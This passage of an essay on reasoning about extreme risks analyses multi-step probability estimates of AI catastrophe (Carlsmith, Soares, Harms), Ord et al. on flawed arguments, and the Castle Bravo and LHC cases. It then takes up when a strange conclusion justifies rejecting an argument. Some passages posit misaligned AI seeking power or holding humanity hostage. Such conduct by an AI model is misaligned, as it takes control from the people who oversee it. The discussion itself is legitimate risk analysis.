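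Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied with his own off-the-cuff figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The table shows both sets.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
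| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive enough to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith treated his 5% as a rough estimate. His low and high guesses for the premises produced estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also pointed out that the 5% was a lower bound, since a laboratory might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022, he reported that his estimate had risen above 10%.

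Soares thought that even the original argument should have led to a much higher number. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each about 50%, which produces about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. An appendix to his report has a version with only three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The result is again about 5%. The agreement is less impressive because the two estimates weren't independent. He says he tried to make the versions consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be to give each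 version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

Soares unintentionally ran a small test of this on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%, and then guessed that the six would give him a lower figure, which they did. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was on guard against this effect. That is a small difference compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69%. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about AI, especially about how hard it is to make safe and whether a disaster would stop short of a complete loss of human control. If Carlsmith had used Soares's figures for just those two premises, the third and fifth in the table, he would have got 27%.

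Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do need many things to happen. His example was a prediction that on next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to multiply the probabilities there would be a mistake. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and in finding whatever makes several premises likely to be true together. If Trump's talent as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, for instance, the forecaster should ask how likely he is to have that talent. For AI, he thought three premises was close to the minimum: someone has to build it, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail. A reasonable person could doubt each of these for a different reason.

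On the fifth premise, Soares had argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so that few disasters of that size would stop short of that. Carlsmith conceded something here, saying he had been thinking of revising his figure to link the two more closely. The objection about conditional probabilities therefore had some merit, but to apply it, Soares needed an argument about what machines could do.

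### Five ways to be saved

The same dispute came up again over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. (Misaligned means that its goals conflict with what people want.) Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes through the estimate in a long rebuttal. It has five places where humanity might escape:

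- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe (70%).
- Ordinary training fails, but better methods work (70%).
- Those fail too, but a near miss frightens people into shutting the machines down (60%).
- Nobody shuts them down, but they are unable to defeat humanity (20%).

A catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, and the probability of that is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he hadn't committed it, because each figure assumed that the earlier escapes had failed. He also pointed out that people who don't multiply at all make the opposite mistake.

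Harms replied that calling an estimate conditional does not make it so. The third escape is supposed to apply only if ordinary training has already failed, but the blogger's reasons for hope there included using reinforcement learning to shape the machine's drives, which is a large part of ordinary training. Harms calls this double counting. If it led the blogger to estimate 30% when he should have estimated 50%, for example, the final figure should be 4.3%.

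Harms also asked why these were separate stages, since the blogger could have merged them into a single 91% chance that someone makes AI safe one way or another. The arithmetic would be identical, but 91% looks like a bold claim about an unsolved technical problem, while two figures of 70% look modest. A useful check on any long list is to merge neighbouring steps and see whether you still believe the number.

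Harms also mentions other routes to catastrophe: people using an obedient AI to do something terrible, a single rogue machine holding humanity hostage, and people gradually giving up power in order to stay competitive. The blogger didn't really overlook the first, because he gave catastrophe through misuse a separate 8%. So 2.6% was never his estimate of the whole danger from AI, and a reader who remembers only that number will think him more than three times as optimistic as he is.

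### When the list makes the answer too high

Yudkowsky's warning is about conjunctive arguments, in which every condition has to hold. People who expect a catastrophe often say their argument is disjunctive, meaning any one of several routes would be enough to cause it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith's report as its example of a conjunctive argument and a 2022 essay by Soares as its example of a disjunctive one.

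A disjunctive argument can mislead in the same ways. Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each 10% because that sounds cautious. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 65%. But if the right figure for each is 1%, the chance is just under 10%. And if all ten depend on the same failure, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is only 10% even if the original figures are right.

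An argument can also be split up by time. Harms imagines someone who says that to survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. This person knows nothing in particular about 2093, so they give survival in that year a cautious-sounding 99%, and do the same for every other year. The chance of catastrophe over the century is then 63%. Harms rightly calls this an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, but here the fallacy makes doom look likely. He gets a similar effect when he lists what a successful shutdown would take: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% for each step, the chance of all five is 33%, not the blogger's 60%.

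Any conjunctive argument for a catastrophe can be turned into a disjunctive argument for survival, as a commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out to Harms. Carlsmith's three-premise version shows how. Read as a catastrophe, it needs all three premises, and 65% × 35% × 20% is 4.6%. Read as survival, it offers three ways out:

- Nobody can build the systems by 2070: 35%.
- Somebody can, but safe ones are not much harder to build: 65% × 65%, or 42.2%.
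- Safe ones are much harder to build, but the unsafe ones do not cause a catastrophe: 65% × 35% × 80%, or 18.2%.

These add up to 95.4%, which is 100% minus 4.6%. The new wording expresses the same beliefs, so it can't correct any mistake in them. Soares made this complaint about the appendix, where Carlsmith had included positively worded versions to counter framing effects.

Soares suggested that survival can also be split into steps that must all go right. For example, it might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be properly uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these were not his own numbers, but an illustration of what a cautious person could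 reach by starting with the conditions for survival.

Someone who finds both Carlsmith's list and this one reasonable has contradicted himself and has to work out where. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three conditions. A mediocre research culture could solve an easy problem, and people might manage with less than twenty years. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold. The chance of catastrophe is then 77.5% if humanity can't survive otherwise, 39% if it still has an even chance, and 8% if it has a 90% chance. The person therefore has to estimate how likely humanity is to survive when something on the list goes wrong, which he can't derive from the list's probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%.

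## What if the argument itself contains a mistake?

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report may be correct, but among a billion equally convincing reports, many would surely contain mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a report gives the probability of catastrophe assuming its argument is sound, so the reader still has to allow for the chance that it isn't.

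If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In the example, P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the reported one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the chance of a flaw is taken to be one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even if the reported probability were zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

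Doubts this small make a large difference only to extreme figures. If the report had said 10%, they would hardly have changed it.

### Where mistakes come from

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, needs a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies matter and where they are, and correct arithmetic. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose. If each has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, given that the ones before it are, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 0.3%.

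An argument can fail because the theory behind it is wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from its temperature and the way heat moves through it, and got 20 to 40 million years, when the true figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. Errors in calculation can also ruin a result. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

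To estimate how common calculation errors are, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff have good reason to get simple sums right. Studies of drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues assumed one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

Ord and colleagues also use retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that they would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues attributed most retractions to honest mistakes, citing a figure of 62%. A later study, described in Retraction Watch's *Majority of retractions are due to misconduct* (2012), looked beyond the journals' own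 notices and attributed only 21.3% to honest error. Since Ord and colleagues set fraud aside, their range should probably come down to between 0.2 and 2 in every 1,000. But retractions include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and thought serious, so the true rate of flaws may be much higher.

Their last piece of evidence is that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong. *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, which reported that figure, attributes most of the errors to rounding or copying. Only one of the 27 errors that could be assessed would have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. That is about 0.4% of all the results checked. Psychologists seem to do worse. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found at least one error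 that serious in 12.9% of nearly 17,000 articles.

The chance of a flaw depends heavily on what counts as one. The formula requires the same definition of "flawed" for both the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is. It would be a mistake to take 11% as the chance of a flaw and then estimate the chance of catastrophe as if every flaw invalidated the argument.

### Castle Bravo

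On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it was 15. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split it into helium and tritium, and tritium is an excellent fuel for a hydrogen bomb. Fallout covered inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

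Ord and colleagues classify the Castle Bravo error as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the relevant theory but left out a reaction that mattered. The case is awkward for Cegłowski, who trusted the laboratory's 1945 calculation about the atmosphere because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. By 1954 physicists knew more about those laws, but the predicted yield was still wrong by a factor of two and a half.

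The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for the uncertainties the designers knew about. The archive lists original predictions for five of the tests in the series, and four of the explosions fell outside their predicted ranges. After Castle Bravo, the scientists raised their forecasts and widened the ranges, and four of the next five tests came out inside them. The exception was a bomb from a rival laboratory. The scientists had raised its forecast from 1 megaton to 1.5, but it yielded only 0.11, so the lesson they had drawn from an earlier mistake made this forecast less accurate.

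An argument about AI can leave something out in the same way. A prediction of an intelligence explosion might leave out something that slows research down, and a safety argument could just as easily leave out a way for a machine to get out of control.

### Black holes at the collider

The main test case for Ord and colleagues is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN smashes protons together. Before it started in 2008, critics feared it might create a tiny black hole that would stay inside the Earth and eventually swallow it.

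Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists' reassurances about black holes from particle colliders changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energy needed to make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that the LHC might do so if space has extra dimensions. In a 2003 report, CERN answered that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that nobody has observed directly. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. Johnson grants that none of this makes the collider dangerous. But anyone who relied on the 1999 reassurance was relying on an argument that other physicists undercut within two years.

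Another argument relied on observation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that the Earth has already survived the cosmic-ray equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. But anything a cosmic ray makes will usually be moving very fast and might fly straight through the planet, whereas something made in the collider could be slow enough to stay.

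Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this by giving several arguments, each of which still works if the ones before it fail:

- Several lines of theory predict that tiny black holes evaporate.
- If they don't evaporate, most would have an electric charge, because the particles that form them do. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and they have done no harm.
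- If they are somehow both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The second argument is especially useful because it is likely to work if the first one fails. A black hole would lose its charge through a process that relies on much the same physics as evaporation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about this process too, so the black holes would keep their charge, as the second argument requires.

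The third argument depends on the distance at which gravity changes from the stronger form it would have with extra dimensions to its ordinary form. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in very dense stars and destroyed them, yet some of these stars have survived for more than a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten without leaving a gap. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) later redid this kind of analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

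If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues agreed that the combination is much stronger than any of its parts, but they did not think it was enough. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the second half of the formula must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

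This seems too strict. If "flawed" means that any one of the arguments contains a serious mistake, a disaster would still require the others to fail. If it means that they have all failed, one in 10,000 is probably much too high. But Ord and colleagues are right that physicists can't settle the matter by producing ever smaller numbers. The years of safe running since 2008 also add little reassurance. Johnson notes that, by Giddings and Mangano's own analysis, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if there is one extra dimension, so only the evidence from the stars rules that case out.

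### Doom and reassurance

The formula also lowers extremely high estimates, as Ord and colleagues mention. An argument might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95%. If there is a 40% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%. With the same assumptions, an argument that put the chance at 99.99% would raise the overall chance only to 62%.

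This supports Cegłowski's complaint about confidence, but 59% is still frighteningly high. To get below 10% with the same figures, a reader would have to be about 94% sure that the argument was flawed, so a vague feeling that something must be wrong with it isn't enough.

The possibility of a mistake also weakens confident reassurance. Jerry Kaplan ranked extinction by AI as about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Someone who agreed with him might put the chance at one in a billion. But if there were a 10% chance that this person's reasoning was flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it was, the chance of extinction would be 0.5%, which is five million times higher. People offering reassurance sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out the number. Johnson reports that CERN told its officials to describe the chance of disaster as zero rather than very small. This is understandable, because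 many listeners treat any chance above zero as a real danger, but no argument could justify saying that the chance is zero.

### The number nobody knows

The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what its value should be for the LHC.

A reasonable starting point for P(X|not A) is whatever the reader would have believed without the argument. Much of the disagreement about AI is over this prior belief. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous for other reasons might put P(X|not A) at 50% instead of 5%, which raises the 59% to 77%. The correction can raise or lower a middling estimate. If Carlsmith's 5% had a 20% chance of resting on a flawed argument, the corrected figure would be about 4% if catastrophe were 1% likely given a flaw, and 10% if it were 30% likely. Carlsmith's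 figure already includes his doubts about each premise, so a reader who counts those doubts again as possible flaws corrects for them twice.

Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that disaster is more likely. Safety arguments for an earlier American collider had used the Earth's survival as evidence that the collisions were harmless. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be left to notice if the Earth were destroyed, so survivors would see much the same thing whether or not such collisions were dangerous. When they corrected for this, they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year.

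Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so some people worry that the formula would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for dropping a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. With a collider or an AI, someone has at least described how the disaster might happen.

### Correcting the correction

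The argument for the formula may itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues consider a very pessimistic case, in which there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. In their original example, the answer is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of their own estimate but still a hundred times the report's. Repeating the 90% discount would bring the answer closer to one in a billion, but each repetition would need its own evidence, as with Hume's endless checks.

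The research on statistical errors has itself been corrected more than once. Besides the mismatched results, García-Berthou and Alcaraz had reported that the last digits of published statistics were unevenly spread, which they blamed on careless rounding. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that they had used the wrong test and that the correct test showed no significant unevenness. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)^3*, then objected that Jeng had overinterpreted a borderline result. They collected 190 more figures from *Nature* and found that the last digits of one kind of statistic were uneven after all, though probably because journals and authors prefer to publish significant results. Each correction relied on a better test or new data, and none changed the finding that about 11% of the results were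 wrong.

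## When should a strange conclusion count against the argument for it?

Let a and b both equal 1. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from each side gives a² − b² = ab − b². This factorises to (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), and cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. So 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 1 = 0.

Most people who meet this proof that 1 = 0 at school know it is wrong before they can find the mistake, which is that cancelling (a − b) means dividing by zero. Someone who never found the mistake would still be right to reject the proof, because its conclusion is better evidence of a mistake than any statistic about how often people make them. Cegłowski called the conclusions of people who worry about AI "preposterous". If they are preposterous in the way that 1 = 0 is, we can reject the arguments for them without finding the faulty step.

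### Moore's hand

A valid argument from "A" and "if A, then B" to B shows only that nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny B. A reader who trusts the premises has to accept B, but one who is sure that B is false can conclude instead that at least one premise is false. Logicians call these moves modus ponens and modus tollens. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, collects disputes in which people agreed about the logic but drew opposite conclusions.

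Sceptics argue from premises about knowledge that nobody can know there is a world outside their own mind. The English philosopher G. E. Moore replied that he had a hand. He was more certain of this than of the sceptics' premises, so he rejected their conclusion and inferred that one of their premises was false. He suspected Bertrand Russell's claim that analogy and induction never give certain knowledge. But as the philosopher Jeremy Fantl points out in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Moore was only "inclined to think" this premise false, and didn't much care where the argument failed.

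Moore's reversal rests on a comparison of how sure he is of each claim. David Lewis defined a "Moorean fact" as something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Thomas Kelly (2005) examines this notion at length in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*. A sceptic may protest that this rules him out "by fiat", an objection William Lycan discusses, and may ask why common sense should be innocent until proven guilty when scepticism is not. Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, disputes that common-sense claims are in general more plausible than philosophical ones.

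Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems false also requires doubting its premises. By Adams's rule, someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion of a valid argument is false must have doubts about its premises that add up to at least 99%. With three premises, he must consider at least one of them no more than 67% likely. A longer argument can be rejected with less doubt about each premise. With eight premises, as in the example chain about AI, thinking each 87% likely could be enough, provided that they hardly ever fail together. If the eight premises are independent and he finds them all equally plausible, he must put each at 56% or below. A reader who calls the conclusion absurd and every premise "pretty likely" may therefore hold inconsistent probabilities.

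People can also use the reversal to protect almost any belief. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, holds that general biological evidence need not make a believer give up belief in the resurrection, just as a man accused of a crime can trust his memory that he didn't do it, however convincing the case against him. The Gwern.net essay quotes a review by Thomas Nagel, who noticed that a footnote extends the same defence to people who take the biblical chronology of creation literally.

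Someone who denies that AI will destroy humanity can't see people alive in 2100 the way Moore could see his hand. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as humanity's survival of every technology so far. This is a good reason to start with a low credence in catastrophe, but it is much weaker than Moore's reason for believing that his hand exists.

### How far should a convincing argument move you?

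Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 1% likely, then reads an argument for it and can't find a mistake. How much she should raise her estimate depends on how often arguments for false claims look this good to her.

Suppose there are 1,000 claims that she finds equally strange, of which 10 are true, with one argument for each. If half the arguments convince her, whether or not their conclusions are true, she will be convinced of 5 true claims and 495 false ones. Being convinced therefore gives her no evidence that a claim is true, and she should stay at 1%.

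Now suppose she finds half the arguments for true claims convincing, but only a tenth of the arguments for false ones. She will be convinced of 5 true claims and 99 false ones, so a claim with a convincing argument has a 5/104, or 4.8%, chance of being true. The claim is nearly five times as likely as it was before the argument, but still probably false. Independent arguments can add up, like the friends' reports about the restaurant, but she would need three of this quality before the claim was more likely true than false.

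So it can be reasonable to say "I can't find anything wrong with your argument, and I still don't believe you", but not about every argument, because the ratio is sometimes much more than five. For example, false theorems may almost never get past a reader who checks short proofs in a subject she knows well.

### Velikovsky and his rebutters

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander makes the case for ignoring some convincing arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever been taken in. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted the book. This went on for several more rounds.

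He stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted, and all of them seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a wave from a meteor strike. At least some of these arguments had to be wrong, and he couldn't tell which from reading them. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would simply believe the professors of archaeology.

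In the terms of the example, Alexander had discovered that his ratio for ancient history was about one. Anyone can run the same test in another field by reading the best arguments for several incompatible views. Someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe unanswerable, and then finds the case against it unanswerable too, has learned that his sense of being convinced is a poor guide on this subject, and should give less weight to both arguments.

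Alexander's conclusion is stronger than his arithmetic supports, though. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a new argument about the Bronze Age was right. If an argument is no evidence either way, he should keep his prior credence, which need not be zero. The difference between zero and a small credence hardly matters for a theory about the Bronze Age, but it matters for a theory about human extinction, because someone who stays at 1% still faces a 1% chance of extinction.

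He trusts his own reason in most matters and applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people should nearly always refuse to follow arguments to strange conclusions, since otherwise any swindler could talk them into anything. He suggests that a clever engineer may be easier to recruit to terrorism because nobody has ever argued the engineer into something stupid, so he hasn't learned to be wary.

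But Alexander concedes that a society would lose something if everyone were this wary. People who never learn to be wary are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, and make enough noise about it that others start to consider it. In the example with 1,000 strange claims, a society that ignores every convincing argument avoids 99 mistakes but misses 5 truths, and whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the truths are.

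### Arguments you can't refute

Fantl defends a similar position with more care. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't say what is wrong with it. He claims that when you know something, you can sometimes meet an apparently flawless argument against it, remain fully confident and still know it. Everyone grants this for Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Fantl extends it to controversial matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

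Fantl starts by arguing that on any controversial question, clever people have a motive to invent arguments for the false side, and many of those arguments will use methods an ordinary person can't evaluate. So even if you know the truth, you should expect that somewhere there is an argument against it that you couldn't refute. If you already expected one, you learn little by finding it. Fantl quotes Kelly, who compares this to choosing the best explanation. Either the argument is sound or you aren't clever enough to find the flaw, and the second, humbler explanation is often better.

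An amateur can therefore sometimes ignore an argument that an expert can't. When a statistician can't find a mistake in a statistical argument, that is surprising and may be evidence that the argument is sound, but it is almost no evidence when someone who has never studied statistics can't find one.

John Stuart Mill would have disagreed, because he thought that a person who can't refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring his own opinion and should suspend judgement. Nathan Ballantyne has objected that the amateur knows an expert in his position would have to lower her confidence, so he should lower his too. Fantl (2024) replies in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that the amateur could just as well presume that an expert would find the flaw. But Fantl allows that the amateur may no longer know what he thought he knew if he learns that experts have looked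 for a flaw and failed to find one. Miriam McCormick makes a different objection in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl’s The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). She argues that there is good reason to engage with at least some of the people who spread harmful falsehoods, in order to change their minds and add to what the community knows.

The greatest difficulty with Fantl's defence is that it works only for people who actually know. He admits that people who wrongly think they know will misapply it. He compares it to the rule that a gun is safe to shoot if it is empty, which is true, but people die when someone wrongly believes a gun is empty.

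This makes his defence much less useful against arguments for AI catastrophe than against arguments that vaccines cause autism. Researchers have studied vaccines in large numbers of children, while nobody has observed how people fare alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% doesn't know that it won't happen, so he has no knowledge for the defence to protect. The same goes for someone who is sure that catastrophe is coming and dismisses every reassuring argument he can't answer.

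### Sequences and clusters

In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he often puts little weight on arguments he can't fault. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he describes sequence thinking as deciding by a single model of the world, in the form "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X". Cluster thinking means considering a decision from several perspectives and weighing the conclusions they lead to, while limiting the influence of the uncertain ones.

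His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to improve the odds that people will eventually colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each, then discounts for doubt. He cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% for weak evidence and by another 50% for possible incompetence. He cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such charities. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it easily could be if it counts everyone who might ever live on other planets.

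Given the same facts, the cluster thinker counts the calculation for space as one weak point in its favour, however large the number. They choose the vaccine charity because it has a decent calculation of its own, a better organisation, the support of experts and a better track record for charities of its type.

Karnofsky also wrote a technical supplement, and Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worked through its formula in a comment. If one model gives an estimate e₁ with uncertainty u₁ and another gives e₂ with uncertainty u₂, the combined estimate is

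(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose a charity does 10 units of good, give or take 5, according to a careful study, and 1,000, give or take 1,000, according to a speculative argument. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives a combined estimate of 10.02. If the speculative estimate were a million, give or take a million, the result would be even closer to 10. The wilder claim has less effect here because its uncertainty grows along with it, and its weight falls with the square of that uncertainty.

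Beckstead thought this could go badly wrong. If one model's estimate is 1,000, give or take 10, and another's is 10,000, give or take 100, the formula gives about 1,089. Yet the second estimate is just as precise in proportion to its size, and it leaves almost no chance that the true figure is near 1,000.

Cluster thinking often comes with what Karnofsky calls "regression to normality", which means that the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be before he takes it seriously. By robust he means, roughly, that his view would probably not change if he learned more. He compares a person who ignores this to a drunk man who has reasoned his way to jumping from a height. The man could try to discount his conclusion because he is drunk, but drunkenness would also impair his choice of discount, so he would do better with a firm rule against jumping from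 heights.

### Hanson's frozen head

Karnofsky objects to sequence thinking mainly because one bad number can make the answer badly wrong. His example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who broke the case for cryonics into ten conditions, such as civilisation surviving and someone being willing to pay for the revival. Hanson gave nine of them an 80% chance and one a 50% chance, which makes the chance of success about 6.7%. If one of the 80% figures should have been one in 100,000, the chance of success falls below one in a million.

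A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, accepted all ten conditions but gave them different probabilities, including 0.1% for the chance that brain science will have good enough models of brain cells. The result was about one in 7 million, half a million times lower than Hanson's.

The most important probability in an argument may belong to a step the speaker hardly mentions. Hanson once took a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan, through the list of steps after lunch. Caplan recalled on Econlib (2010) that Hanson spent almost all his time on the scientific ones. But the plan was to revive Hanson as a computer simulation, and Caplan doubted that this would be any use to Hanson, which neuroscience could not settle. Caplan wrote that a 5% chance of ten more healthy years would justify the expense, but not a 5% chance of a mere simulation with a one-in-a-million chance of reviving the actual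 person.

Capping the weight of strange arguments has drawbacks too. In the comments, Robert Wiblin imagined someone who believes that the solar system is all there is and compares a space charity with an ordinary one. The space charity gets full marks for potential but narrowly loses. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but the space charity still loses because its score for potential can't go any higher. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers fail less often but fail worse, because they miss the cases where the stakes are highest. Beckstead similarly argued that if you can imagine how doing something would cause a nuclear meltdown, you want a method that lets you refuse, even though refusing might be odd, rude and against company policy.

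Helen Toner asked how to tell a cluster thinker from someone who is rationalising, since both give a new reason whenever you refute the last one. Karnofsky answered that it is often hard to tell, and that he had mistaken each for the other.

Karnofsky nonetheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. Someone who writes out a chain of reasoning exposes each assumption to criticism, and can reach ideas that custom and expert opinion would have blocked. Karnofsky himself once resisted several ideas because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, and later decided that people had researched them far more thoroughly than he had realised. They included views about which global catastrophes are most worrying, held by some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

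Karnofsky proposes using sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to decide what to do. Someone trying to change his mind should therefore make an argument's premises less uncertain or find unrelated reasons for its conclusion, because the lack of a visible flaw is not enough. But he says that cluster thinking often settles what to do without settling what to believe, so someone who uses it to reject a proposal about AI may still have no idea how likely the catastrophe is.

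### Borrowing other people's common sense

In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their shared way of judging evidence "elite common sense". To use it, you find out what such people think, identify any information or analysis they lack, and then ask what *they* would conclude from it.

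They must be people whom many others would recognise as trustworthy, for example because of their success in science or business. If you choose people who impress you personally, they will probably share your blind spots. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or the equivalent.

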